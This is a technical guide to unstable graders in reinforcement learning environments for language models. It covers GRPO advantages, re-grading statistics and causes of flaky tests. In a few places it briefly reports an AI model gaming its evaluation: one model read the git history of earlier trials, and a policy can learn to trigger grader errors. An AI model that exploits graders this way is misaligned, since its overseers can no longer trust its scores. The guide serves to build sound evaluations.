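# Unstable graders in reinforcement learning environments: finding them, what they do to training, and how to test a grader beforehand

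## What a grader does and what it means for one to be unstable

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. In programming, mathematics and tool use, software usually does the scoring. The program or model that scores an attempt is called the grader (many papers say "verifier"), and the task, its sandbox and its grader together make up a training environment. Some graders are unstable, meaning that they may pass a recorded attempt the first time they grade it and fail the same attempt the second time, so a model that trains on their scores learns partly from chance.

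### One task, from prompt to update

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, outlines a coding task in which a login function accepts empty passwords and the model has to fix it. The policy, which is the model in training, reads the source files, edits them, runs commands and stops. Its outputs, its tool calls and the state it leaves behind form the trajectory. The state matters because a model's final message can be false. In another example from Anthropic, a booking agent's message states that a flight is booked, but the database may hold no reservation.

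Then the grader runs. In the usual design for coding tasks, as described in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the grader applies the policy's patch to a snapshot of the repository and runs the tests in a container. It passes the patch only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do. For the login task, one test submits an empty password and another submits a null value, and the function must reject both. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

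A single iteration of training has four steps in the account that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give. The system samples a group of G trajectories for one prompt, scores each, compares each score with the rest of the group, and updates the policy. The update is a policy gradient. For each trajectory, the algorithm works out which way to move the model's parameters to make that trajectory more likely. It moves them that way if the trajectory did better than its group, the opposite way if it did worse, and further the larger the difference:

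Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate, x for the prompt, yᵢ for the i-th trajectory and π(yᵢ | x) for the probability that the policy gives it. Aᵢ is the advantage, which is how far the trajectory's reward is above or below the group's average. The grader enters the formula only through Aᵢ, and no other term contains information about whether the login function works.

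*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the most common way of computing the advantage, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older method PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the group itself as the yardstick:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

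Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the login task. Two patches are right, six don't handle the null value, and the grader judges all eight correctly. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing trajectory has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one patch were right, its advantage would be +2.65 and that of each of the other seven −0.38. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of increasing advantages in groups where nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong. If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

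When the grader scores only the finished attempt, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in it the same advantage. One bit from the grader therefore sets the direction of the update for the whole attempt.

### Tests, answer checkers and judges

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, sorts graders by what they compare a response with. A test suite executes the response. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, using string rules, numeric tolerance or symbolic algebra. A model judge is a language model that reads the response and grades it.

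Anthropic lists reproducibility among the strengths of graders written as code and non-determinism among the weaknesses of model graders. This is a reasonable first expectation, but it fits test suites less well than answer checkers. Ding and colleagues note that a test verdict depends on both the tests and their environment, including the container image, the network, and the limits on processor, memory and time. Software engineers call a test flaky when it passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the code, and *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to flakiness. A checker that compares strings returns the same verdict every time, even when the verdict is wrong, such as when it rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2".

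Many environments combine several graders. Anthropic's version of the login task, for example, adds a model judge with a rubric for code quality to the two tests. If every component must pass, one unstable component makes the whole verdict unstable. The pass rates of independent components multiply, so three components that each pass a correct patch 95% of the time all pass it only about 86% of the time.

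### Four explanations for a surprising result

When the login task passes one day and fails the next, or a patch that looks right earns 0, the cause may be the policy, the environment during the attempt, or the grader. The grader can be at fault in two different ways.

The policy may have written a different patch. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that a model's single-run success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some of this variation remained at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Training depends on this kind of variation, because eight identical attempts would each get an advantage of zero.

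The environment may also have behaved differently while the policy was running, for example because a tool call timed out or an earlier run left files behind. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some of its internal evaluations by reading the git history of previous trials. In such cases the two trajectories differ, and the grader may have judged both correctly.

Strictly speaking, a grader is unstable when it gives different verdicts on the same trajectory. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two model judges repeatedly compared the same pairs of responses at temperature 1. Their preferences changed at a mean "flip rate" of about 14%, and one judge's rate reached 56% on one reasoning question. Test suites can be far more stable. Ding and colleagues took 1,929 recorded evaluations of coding agents, froze the patches and graded each patch three times under nominally identical conditions.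 Two evaluations got mixed verdicts, both on the same task. Because the first figure measures preferences between pairs and the second measures pass or fail, they can't be used to calculate how much more stable tests are than judges, but they show how little one can assume about a grader before measuring it.

The last possibility is a persistent error, a wrong verdict that comes back every time. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a case from a training environment. The task supplies a small web server that accepts file uploads only as a named form field and returns an error code for anything else. The grader's end-to-end test sends the file as raw data, without the form field, and expects a success code. An agent that followed the instructions passed three of the four tests and earned a reward of 0, as any faithful solution would. A persistent error can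 also favor wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report an answer checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. Faulty tasks can make up a large share of a collection. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken in some way.

Re-grading separates instability from the other three explanations by running the grader again on a frozen trajectory, without the policy. It must be the same grader in the same starting state, which is easy to get wrong. In the re-execution by Ding and colleagues, 23 recorded verdicts differed from all six later gradings of the same patch. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web address, which the isolated replay could not reach, and seven followed a revision of the list of required tests. The remaining seven had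 no known cause and did not recur on a second machine. The researchers call such differences drift and count them separately from instability. Changing the test list or the network access in effect changes the grader, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tying every verdict to the version of the submitted work, the version of the grader and the identity of the environment it ran in.

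### Pass probability, and why stable does not mean correct

A trajectory's pass probability q is the long-run share of its gradings that pass. The grader is stable on the trajectory if q is 0 or 1 and unstable if q is anywhere in between. At q = 0.9, for instance, two gradings disagree 18% of the time. Because q depends on both the trajectory and the grader, a test suite may be stable on most patches and unstable on the few that run close to its time limit.

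Nothing in this definition refers to the truth. Whether the verdict repeats and whether it is right are separate properties, and all four combinations occur:

| | Verdict right, always or mostly | Verdict wrong, always or mostly |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** (q is 0 or 1) | Tests pass a correct login patch on every run (q = 1) | A grader that passes everything passes a faulty patch on every run (q = 1) |
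| **Unstable** (q in between) | Tests pass a correct patch but crash now and then (q = 0.95) | A judge passes a faulty patch in seven gradings out of ten (q = 0.7) |

A grader that passes everything scores perfectly on any test of repeatability. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) makes the same point about judges that choose between two answers, noting that one that always picks the answer shown first agrees with itself completely. Milder cases appeared among the 16 judges it tested for both repeatability and position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, yet their choices deviated by 19 and 12.5 percentage points from an even split between the two positions.

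### Error rates and Youden's J

Two rates describe how often a grader is wrong. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect trajectories that it passes, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct trajectories that it fails. Youden's J combines them:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that passes correct and incorrect work equally often has J = 0, whether it grades at random or passes everything. A grader with negative J passes incorrect work more often than correct work. Rad and colleagues derive that the sign of J determines whether training improves or degrades the policy.

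In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write graders for 222 agent tasks and ran those graders on solutions of known quality. The best model in their common setup, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote graders that accepted 67.4% of the valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of the invalid ones, averaged over tasks. That is an FNR of about 33%, an FPR of about 5% and a J of 0.62. In the records they analysed more closely, 88–96% of the false rejections came from graders that failed every solution to their task. Those graders are entirely stable, so re-grading would not have detected the problem.

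Instability contributes to both error rates, which can be expressed in terms of the pass probability q. The FPR is the average q over incorrect trajectories, and the FNR is the average of 1 − q over correct ones. Any correct trajectory with q below 1 therefore adds to the FNR, and any incorrect one with q above 0 adds to the FPR. Ding and colleagues saw both kinds of error in a second experiment, on SWE-Bench Pro. On one task, an intermittent crash made the reference solution fail one of three identical runs. On another, a patch that the benchmark had recorded as failing passed one run and failed all the others.

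Some grading software turns random failures into low grades. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a fine-tuning service that the company is retiring, a Python grader that raises an exception returns a grade of 0. An intermittent bug in the grader therefore has the same effect on training as a wrong answer. Yin and colleagues record crashes and time-outs separately from real rejections, which keeps the cause visible.

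Error rates alone cannot show whether a grader is unstable. Suppose a grader judges 100 correct and 100 incorrect trajectories, and is always right except on ten of each kind, where its verdict is a fair coin toss. Its expected FPR and FNR are 5% each, and J is 0.9. A second grader is always wrong on the same five correct and five incorrect trajectories and right on the rest. It is fully stable but has the same rates and J, so telling the two graders apart requires grading the same trajectories more than once.

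The difference can matter to training because, as Gupta and Joshi put it, a policy can learn to trigger an error that depends on some property of the response but cannot learn to trigger a random one. A verdict that changes between gradings may still be partly predictable, because the probability of a pass can depend on the response even when each outcome is left to chance. If a judge passes a certain style of wrong answer half the time, that style earns half a point on average, and the policy can learn to produce it consistently.

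### The order of work

Measuring the instability comes first because re-grading needs only computing time and stored trajectories, with no new attempts or labels of what is correct. Tracing the cause comes next because the cause determines which responses to the instability are legitimate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* allows a retry when the submitted work and the grader were identical across attempts and the environment differed, but calls the same retry loop against a deterministic grader "score-shopping". Once the size and cause of the instability are known, one can estimate the harm to training and decide whether to repair the grader, grade repeatedly, correct for the noise or drop the task.

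The search for loopholes and wrongful rejections should come after an unstable grader is fixed, because the fix can make the grader stable but wrong. For example, cutting off a grader's network access and giving it a fixed store of software packages removes one source of changing verdicts. Ding and colleagues tried this on eleven tasks chosen for their sensitivity to the change, and stocked each store with the packages that the task's reference solution needs. The reference solution passed on all eleven tasks. Of 15 other patches that had passed before, six now failed on every run, then passed again once the grader had the packages they needed.

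## Measuring instability by grading the same trajectory repeatedly

Re-grading requires little arithmetic. Most mistakes come from letting the trajectory or its state change between gradings, or from concluding that the grader is stable after only a few identical verdicts.

### Freezing the trajectory

What to store depends on what the grader reads. A model judge or an answer checker usually needs only the text of the response. A test suite needs the policy's patch and the exact container image. If the policy works on a database or a running service, the record also needs a snapshot of its state when the policy stopped. The snapshot is unnecessary if replaying the actions rebuilds the final state. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes simulated business software that allows this because it starts from a seeded state and responds to every action deterministically. If actions have random effects,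 a replay may end in a different state, and a changed verdict may then be correct.

Each grading should start from the stored state, preferably in a new container, because tests write files, fill caches and leave processes running. Suppose one of the tests for the login task creates a user account and never deletes it. A second grading in the same container fails because the account already exists. The grader looks unstable, but this failure would never happen in training, which opens a new container every time.

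The replay also has to prepare the work exactly as the original grader did. Ding and colleagues took their frozen patches from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. That system had removed the agent's edits to test files before grading, so applying the full patches would have meant grading different work. The researchers caught the mismatch by comparing file sizes and checksums. They also ran the stored test logs through the grading code again, which reproduced 5,999 of 6,006 archived verdicts. That check only repeats the reading of the results, without applying patches or running tests, so a match is no evidence that the tests are stable.

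The reference solution should pass before the repeats begin, because re-grading cannot detect an environment that fails everything. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of a small coding agent, started with 129 public tasks, but only 37 passed with their own reference solution. Adding missing test packages raised the number to 68, and installing package versions that suited each code snapshot raised it to 105.

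### Choosing trajectories and conditions

The trajectories should come from the policy that is about to enter training. A reference solution may finish its tests in 10 seconds, while a model's less efficient patch takes 58 seconds of a 60-second limit.

A plain random sample consists mostly of easy cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), a model judge compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each and gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them. It is therefore better to sample from separate strata: clear passes, clear fails, borderline trajectories (a single failing test, or a judge's score close to the cutoff), and trajectories whose grading runs close to the time limit. The log should also record each stratum's share of the policy's ordinary output, because those shares are the weights used to calculate the overall instability rate.

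The repeats should cover the conditions that training will produce, including different machines, light and heavy load, different test orders and different times of day. Ding and colleagues repeated their three gradings of each patch with a quarter of a processor instead of four processors. The majority verdict changed on only two evaluations, the same two whose verdicts had already been mixed.

The range of conditions can also be too wide. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, repeatedly ran the test suite of Qiskit Terra, the core library of a quantum-computing toolkit. When they shared early results with its developers, the developers pointed out that the runs used more parallelism than the project's own testing does. The researchers reduced the parallelism and then saw less flakiness.

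The container image, list of tests and network access should stay the same across repeated gradings. When Ding and colleagues repeated their work with rebuilt images, the majority verdict changed on 16 of the 1,929 evaluations, so a new image needs its own series of gradings.

When a model judge runs behind a commercial interface, the provider may answer a repeated request from a cache, which would make the judge look more stable than it is. Ayyagari did not rule this out and calls the measured rates a lower bound. Adding a meaningless unique string to each request would prevent cached answers.

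The log should record the machine, start time, duration, random seed, test order, verdict and component results for every grading. Component results matter because a constant verdict can hide an unstable component. Suppose a patch for the login task always fails the test for null values but passes the test for empty passwords only on some runs. The verdict is always a fail, so q is 0. Once the policy learns to handle null values, the verdict depends on the empty-password test, and the grader that looked stable starts giving inconsistent verdicts.

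The log should label crashes, time-outs and unreadable output as such. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of one judge's responses contained no readable verdict, mostly because the judge got stuck repeating itself until it hit the length limit. If the training system gives such a response a reward of 0, the measurement should also count it as a fail, with the cause noted.

### How many gradings it takes

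In k independent gradings of one trajectory, the verdicts all agree if all pass, which has probability q^k, or if all fail, which has probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of seeing at least one change is therefore:

P(change) = 1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k

The formula is symmetric, so a trajectory that passes 90% of the time is as hard to catch as one that fails 90% of the time. The difficulty depends on the minority rate, which is the long-run share of the rarer verdict.

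| Minority rate | 3 gradings | 10 gradings | 29 gradings | 50 gradings | Gradings for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 6 |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 95% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 25% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 2,995 |

For small minority rates p, the last column follows from a formula that Kim and colleagues use to plan test runs: n ≥ ln(1 − target) / ln(1 − p), where the target is the desired chance of seeing the rarer verdict at least once.

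If k gradings of the same trajectory all agree, the 95% upper bound on the minority rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k, because a higher rate would produce such agreement less than 5% of the time. Ten identical verdicts put the bound at 26% (the approximation gives 30%), and 100 put it at 3%. Three identical verdicts don't rule out any minority rate at this level, because even a fair coin gives three equal results a quarter of the time.

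The rule also applies to a set of trajectories. If you grade 500 trajectories twice each and find no disagreements, the upper bound on their disagreement rate is about 0.6%. Ding and colleagues tested an offline grading option on 59 patches that it could affect. It rejected none of them, but with so few patches they could only bound the rejection rate at 4.95%. Lowering the bound to 3% would take 99 patches with no rejections.

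The more parts a grader has, the smaller the minority rate worth investigating. Kim and colleagues ran the Qiskit Terra suite 10,000 times for each of 23 releases and found 62 flaky tests among about 27,000, with a median failure probability of 0.0009. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs, but less than a 5% chance in 50. Alone, such a test would corrupt one reward in a thousand. But a grader that requires 500 of them to pass, each failing independently, would fail a correct patch in 39% of gradings. Repeating the full grading measures that combined effect directly, and ten gradings would almost certainly reveal it.

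All these figures assume that the gradings are independent. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated runs often share a machine's state, warmed-up caches and competing jobs, so failures cluster and long stretches without one are more common than the formula predicts. Ten gradings in a row on one idle machine provide less evidence of a grader's stability than ten on different machines over several days.

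### The three-rerun filter

Many environment builders check stability by grading the reference solution three times. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for two collections of programming tasks, SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, with separate sandboxes, different random seeds and shuffled test orders. They kept a task only if its tests gave identical results all three times. The filter discarded 6.8% of the SWE-Gym candidates (166 of 2,438) and 9.4% of the SWE-rebench candidates. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) applies the same rule in three independent containers, while *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports only that the reference tests were run "several times".

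According to the table above, three runs miss 25% of tasks whose verdict on the reference solution is a coin flip, and 73% of those with a minority rate of 10%. The number of discarded tasks therefore only roughly indicates how many unstable ones remain. If every unstable SWE-Gym task were a coin flip, 166 discards would mean that about 55 unstable tasks remained among the 2,272 that passed the filter. If every unstable task had a minority rate of 10%, about 450 would remain, a fifth of those that passed. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the actual mix of minority rates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some unpredictability remained after filtering, in tests that depend on the order in which the file system lists files.

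More repeats catch many more unstable tasks. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 runs. Fifty runs catch nearly every task with a minority rate of 10%, but only 39% of those with a rate of 1%. Retrying after a failure, however, can let unstable tasks in. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries a failed reference solution up to ten times. If one pass is enough to admit a task, a task whose reference solution passes half the time will almost always get in.

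However many times the filter grades the reference solution, it estimates q for only one trajectory per task. Training will use thousands of others, many of them slower, longer or dependent on different packages. The filter takes little compute and removes the worst tasks, but it should come before re-grading the policy's own trajectories, not replace it.

### Twenty disagreements in 500

Suppose a team samples 500 trajectories at random from its policy, grades each one twice and finds that the two verdicts differ on 20. Ding and colleagues' 11,574 gradings took 68.55 container-hours, or about 21 seconds each. At that speed, the team's 1,000 gradings would take only about six hours in a single container.

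The estimated disagreement rate is 20/500, or 4%, with a 95% interval from 2.6% to 6.1% by the Wilson method, which works well for small proportions. The interval assumes 500 independent trajectories. If they come from only 50 tasks, disagreements will probably cluster on a few of them and the real uncertainty is larger. Ding and colleagues found two unstable evaluations out of 1,929 and give an upper bound of 0.33% per evaluation. Both came from the same task, out of 200 tasks, and the upper bound they give per task is 2.35%.

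Sampling by stratum also changes the estimate. Suppose the team had instead drawn 125 trajectories from each of the four strata and found 1 disagreement among the clear passes, 1 among the clear fails, 6 among the borderline cases and 12 near the time limit. That is also 20 in 500, or 4%. If the strata make up 45%, 40%, 10% and 5% of what the policy normally produces, the weighted disagreement rate is only 1.6%, so the unweighted rate would overstate the problem for training as a whole. The team should look first at the trajectories near the time limit, where the rate is 9.6%.

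A 4% disagreement rate in the random sample could come from very different graders. If every trajectory has a minority rate of 2%, two gradings disagree with probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%. If 8% of the trajectories have a minority rate of 50% and the rest are perfectly stable, the probability is 0.08 × 0.5, or 4%. The team can't tell these cases apart with only two gradings per trajectory, however many trajectories it adds.

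To resolve this, the team should take the 20 trajectories whose first two verdicts disagreed and grade each one ten more times, for 200 gradings in all. It should count only the new verdicts, because the trajectories were selected for having two different verdicts, and including those would pull every estimate towards one half. The middle row below adds an intermediate case.

| Source of the 4% | Unstable trajectories in the sample | Of the 20, expected to be unanimous in ten new gradings | Typical new verdicts |
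|---|---|---|---|
| Minority rate of 2% everywhere | 500 | 16 | 10 to 0 |
| Minority rate of 10% on 22% of trajectories | 111 | 7 | 9 to 1 |
| Coin flips on 8% of trajectories | 40 | 0 | 5 to 5 |

Grading the other 480 trajectories again would be a poor use of the same effort. With two more gradings each, about 19 would show a change if the noise is spread evenly, and about 15 if it is concentrated in coin-flip trajectories, 20 of which would still be undetected among the 480. That difference is too small to tell the two cases apart, and measuring it would take 960 gradings. Those gradings are worth doing only later, once the first 200 gradings have pointed to coin-flip trajectories and the team wants to find the remaining ones.

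### Disagreement rate, share that ever changes, and alpha

Published figures on grader stability use several measures, some of which share the name "flip rate". Ayyagari's flip rate is the disagreement rate, which is the share of pairs of gradings that differ for each item, averaged over items. When a verdict has two possible values, this rate cannot exceed 50% in the long run, but it can be slightly higher in a small sample. For example, five passes and five fails in ten gradings give 25 differing pairs out of 45, or 56%.

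Another common measure is the share of items whose verdict ever changes, which Ayyagari calls the waver fraction. It grows with the number of gradings, so a figure from ten gradings can't stand beside one from three. Dividing the disagreement rate by the waver fraction gives the average disagreement among the items that changed, or conditional intensity. For the two extreme cases from the worked example, with ten gradings of every trajectory and half of them passing, the measures come out as follows:

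| Measure | 2% minority rate everywhere | Coin flips on 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Share that ever changes | 18% | 8% |
| Disagreement among those that changed | 21% | 50% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Reporting the waver fraction and the intensity separately recovers information that the average loses. In Ayyagari's main study, the principal judge had a disagreement rate of 4.9% on 5,000 comparisons and an intensity of about 40%, which implies that roughly 12% of comparisons ever changed. Two dissenting verdicts in ten give an intensity of 36%, so the verdict on a typical wavering comparison changed more than rarely but not quite as often as if it were random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found a mean rate of about 14%, but for each judge, eight of the 29 questions had a rate above 20%.

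Krippendorff's alpha corrects observed disagreement for the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement rate, and Dₑ is the rate expected from pairing verdicts at random from the whole pool. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha depends on the pool's pass rate because Dₑ does. With 4% disagreement, alpha is 0.92 if half the verdicts are passes but 0.58 if only 5% are, even though verdicts repeat equally often in both cases. Alpha can also be high when a group of the verdicts is worthless. In the coin-flip case, 460 of the 500 trajectories are stable, so alpha is 0.92 overall, but it is 0 among the other 40.

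*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows a related problem with KR-20, an older reliability coefficient for items scored pass or fail. On one set of responses, a scorer that makes no errors gets a KR-20 of 0.52, the same as the judge being tested, so that value is not evidence of a mediocre judge. For a grader used in training, the disagreement rate within each stratum is easier to interpret than either coefficient.

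Averages over the whole set are the least sensitive measure of instability. In the coin-flip case, the overall pass rate has a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points across repeated gradings of the set, because changes from pass to fail mostly cancel changes from fail to pass. Ayyagari found similar stability in a ranking of ten models: the principal judge's top one, top three and top five were the same in all ten repetitions, despite item-level disagreement of about 5%. This is reassuring when the goal is to find the best model, but training uses each verdict separately, and a stable average is not evidence that the individual rewards are stable.

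### What repetition on one machine misses

Re-grading detects only the instability that appears under the conditions of the measurement. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, took 137 tests that a much larger earlier study had confirmed as flaky and ran them on their own workstation. They planned to run each test 100 times normally and 100 times with Shaker, a tool that puts load on the processor and memory. Only 62 tests (45.3%, 95% interval 37.2% to 53.6%) both passed and failed at least once. Of the other 75 tests, 61 passed every time, one failed every time, and 13 had too few complete runs.

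More runs might uncover many more flaky tests, although Leal and colleagues infer from the 61 constant passes that they would uncover few. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of passing 200 times in a row, and over half of the flaky tests in Qiskit Terra failed at most that often. The condition that made some of the 61 fail may no longer be present, and others may fail too rarely for 200 runs to reveal it. Either way, for someone accepting an environment, 200 identical verdicts put an upper bound of about 1.5% on the rate of the opposite verdict on the machine that produced them, and no bound on the rate on a different machine.

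Adding load revealed some failures that repetition without load missed. One test, which allows a timer an error of 10 milliseconds, passed all 100 normal runs but failed 6 of 100 under load. Another, which checks that a proxy has already recorded two web requests, went from 0 failures to 51. Across the whole sample, though, load exposed 51 flaky tests and repetition without load exposed 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Load is one of several conditions to vary, and adding it does not reduce the number of gradings needed.

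The study also ran each test alone and left out tests whose result depends on the order of the suite. These order-dependent tests made up 59% of the flaky tests in the earlier collection. A grader that runs the whole suite in training should therefore also run the whole suite during re-grading, with the same hardware and sandbox. A supplier's record of stable verdicts on its own servers is a reason to expect stability, but the buyer still has to measure it.

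### Re-grading and re-running

Rerunning the policy doesn't isolate the grader's instability, because each run produces a new trajectory. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times each on the same 150 tool-calling tasks at temperature 0. Their grader is a program that checks the function names and arguments in a model's call against a list of accepted values. It always gives the same call the same verdict, so any change in the result has to come from the model. The result changed at least once on one, three and four tasks for the three models, or 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7%.

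When the requests were reworded without changing their meaning, the typical spread in matched results was 11 to 58 times the spread between plain re-runs. The average again hid most of this variation. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored between 80% and 82% under all four wordings, but which tasks passed changed from one wording to another. Chen and colleagues conclude that further re-runs add little precision in their setting and that testing other wordings is a better use of computing time. Their advice concerns single tool calls graded by exact comparison, so it isn't a reason to skip re-grading when the grader is a test suite or a model judge.

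On longer tasks the policy varies far more. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, 9 of 48 coding tasks (18.75%) changed outcome between two runs of the same agent with the same setup, while the number of solved tasks only rose from 25 to 28. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen or browser, ran four models twice on 278 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 1.4% between runs, but individual results changed, mostly on medium and hard tasks, so the benchmark reports agreement on each task as well as the pass rate.

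A change between two runs of the policy can come from the new trajectory, from the grader or from both. Re-grading makes it possible to separate them. For one task, let p be the average pass probability over the trajectories that the policy produces. Then the chance that two fresh attempts get different verdicts splits into two parts:

2p(1 − p) = mean of 2q(1 − q) + 2 · variance of q

The first term on the right is the disagreement rate from re-grading, and the second comes from real differences between trajectories, as measured by the grader. Both terms can be averaged over tasks. If re-grading the frozen patches of an agent like the one in *One Run Is Not Enough* gave a disagreement rate of 4%, the grader would account for about a fifth of the 18.75%. If the rate were zero, all of that variation would come from the patches.

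## Tracing the cause: tests, sandboxes and model judges

Repeated grading shows which trajectories' verdicts changed, but not why. The way to find the reason is to grade the same trajectories again with one condition changed and the rest held fixed.

The grading log can shorten the search. The first step is to compare the failing and passing runs of the component whose result changed, which may be a single test or one item in a judge's rubric. A failed assertion usually points to the test or the code under test, whereas a log that stops mid-line points to the sandbox. If the failures share a machine, a time of day or a test order, that factor is the first one to vary.

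If a trajectory used to fail one grading in ten, 29 straight passes under the changed condition are reasonable evidence that the change removed the cause. Failures cluster in time, so alternating between the old and new conditions is better than running one block of each.

Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 116 projects in *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests*. They ran each project's tests ten times under each of nine combinations of operating system and Node.js version (Node.js runs JavaScript outside a browser). In 65 projects the results depended on the environment, and only five projects had failures from other causes. Most of the environmental failures appeared on the first run after a change. A grader with such a test can be stable on each type of machine and still return different results across a fleet of mixed machines.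 The re-runs located the failures but not their causes, so two researchers read each error message and traced it through the code.

### Causes inside the tests

Tests that share a database, a file or a global variable can affect one another. Suppose one test for the login task locks an account by entering five wrong passwords, and another test logs in to the same account. The second test passes alone but fails after the first. In a fixed order this would happen every time, but parallel workers and plug-ins that shuffle tests change the order between runs. A sign of this problem is that any given order produces the same verdict every time. The test responsible can be found by rerunning the failing order with only half of the earlier tests, keeping whichever half causes the failure, and repeating. With 200 earlier tests, this takes about eight runs if a single test is responsible. Conversely,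 a test may pass only because an earlier one created the account it needs.

A test can become unreliable when it sets a fixed time limit on an operation whose duration varies. Hashemi and colleagues give the example of a setup function that must clear a database within ten seconds. When the database responds slowly, the test fails before it has checked anything. Such failures become more common under load, and the failing runs tend to last exactly as long as the limit. Raising only the limit, say tenfold, can confirm the diagnosis. If the failures disappear, the operation was slow. If the failing runs now take ten times as long, two parts of the program are probably waiting for each other and will never finish.

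The following test has a fixed wait. The login function writes its audit record in the background, and the log starts out empty.

```python
def test_login_is_recorded(audit_log):
    login("ana", "correct-password")
    time.sleep(0.1)
    assert audit_log.count("ana") == 1
```

On a busy machine the record may take longer than a tenth of a second to arrive, and a correct patch fails. The repaired version waits for the record itself, with a generous upper limit:

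```python
def test_login_is_recorded(audit_log):
    login("ana", "correct-password")
    deadline = time.monotonic() + 10
    while audit_log.count("ana") == 0 and time.monotonic() < deadline:
        time.sleep(0.01)
    assert audit_log.count("ana") == 1
```

A patch that never writes the record still fails, but ten seconds later. The repair has a small weakness, because a faulty patch that writes the record twice may pass if the second copy arrives after the check.

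Race conditions are a related problem. If two threads update the same counter, the result depends on which one finishes first. The failing run usually shows a wrong value, not a timeout, so a longer time limit doesn't help. Running the same tests with a single worker thread should make the failures disappear.

Clock problems are easy to miss because gradings run close together may all agree. Suppose the login code stores the date of a session in UTC, and the test compares it with the machine's local date. On a machine set to New York winter time, the two dates differ from 7 p.m. until midnight, so the test fails during those five hours every day, but ten gradings in one afternoon all pass. Failures at the same hours on every machine point to the clock, as do failures that begin on a certain date and never stop, such as after a certificate expires. Grading the same trajectory with the clock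 set to noon, to just before midnight and to the last day of a month will reproduce most clock problems. Testing the effect of the time zone takes a separate run.

A test can give random results even if no code calls a random function. Each time Python starts, it mixes a random value into the hashes of strings, so the order of items in a set of strings may change from one run to the next. A test that expects "admin, editor" then fails when the code returns "editor, admin", so the typical sign is a failure with the right items in the wrong order. Grading the same patch several times under each of ten fixed hash seeds can isolate the cause. If the verdict is repeatable under every seed but differs between seeds, hash order is responsible. Using one fixed seed for training would hide the fault, because a correct patch would fail every time if that seed put its items in the wrong order. The test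 should ignore order unless the task specifies one.

Network calls can make a verdict unstable when a server is down, limits requests or returns different content. Short outages cause scattered failures, often on several tasks that use the same server at once. A changed web page or a new package version can change the verdict from a certain date onward. Grading with the live network, with the network off and with recorded responses helps show whether the network is responsible. If the verdict is constant with recorded responses but varies with the live network, the cause lies outside the container.

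Lasting changes are common in task collections that depend on outside services. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and found that 28 needed repair. Of these, 12 had broken because a package, public interface or web page changed after release. In a similar failure on a document-typesetting task, a broken build left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, and it passed work that the repaired grader rejects. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

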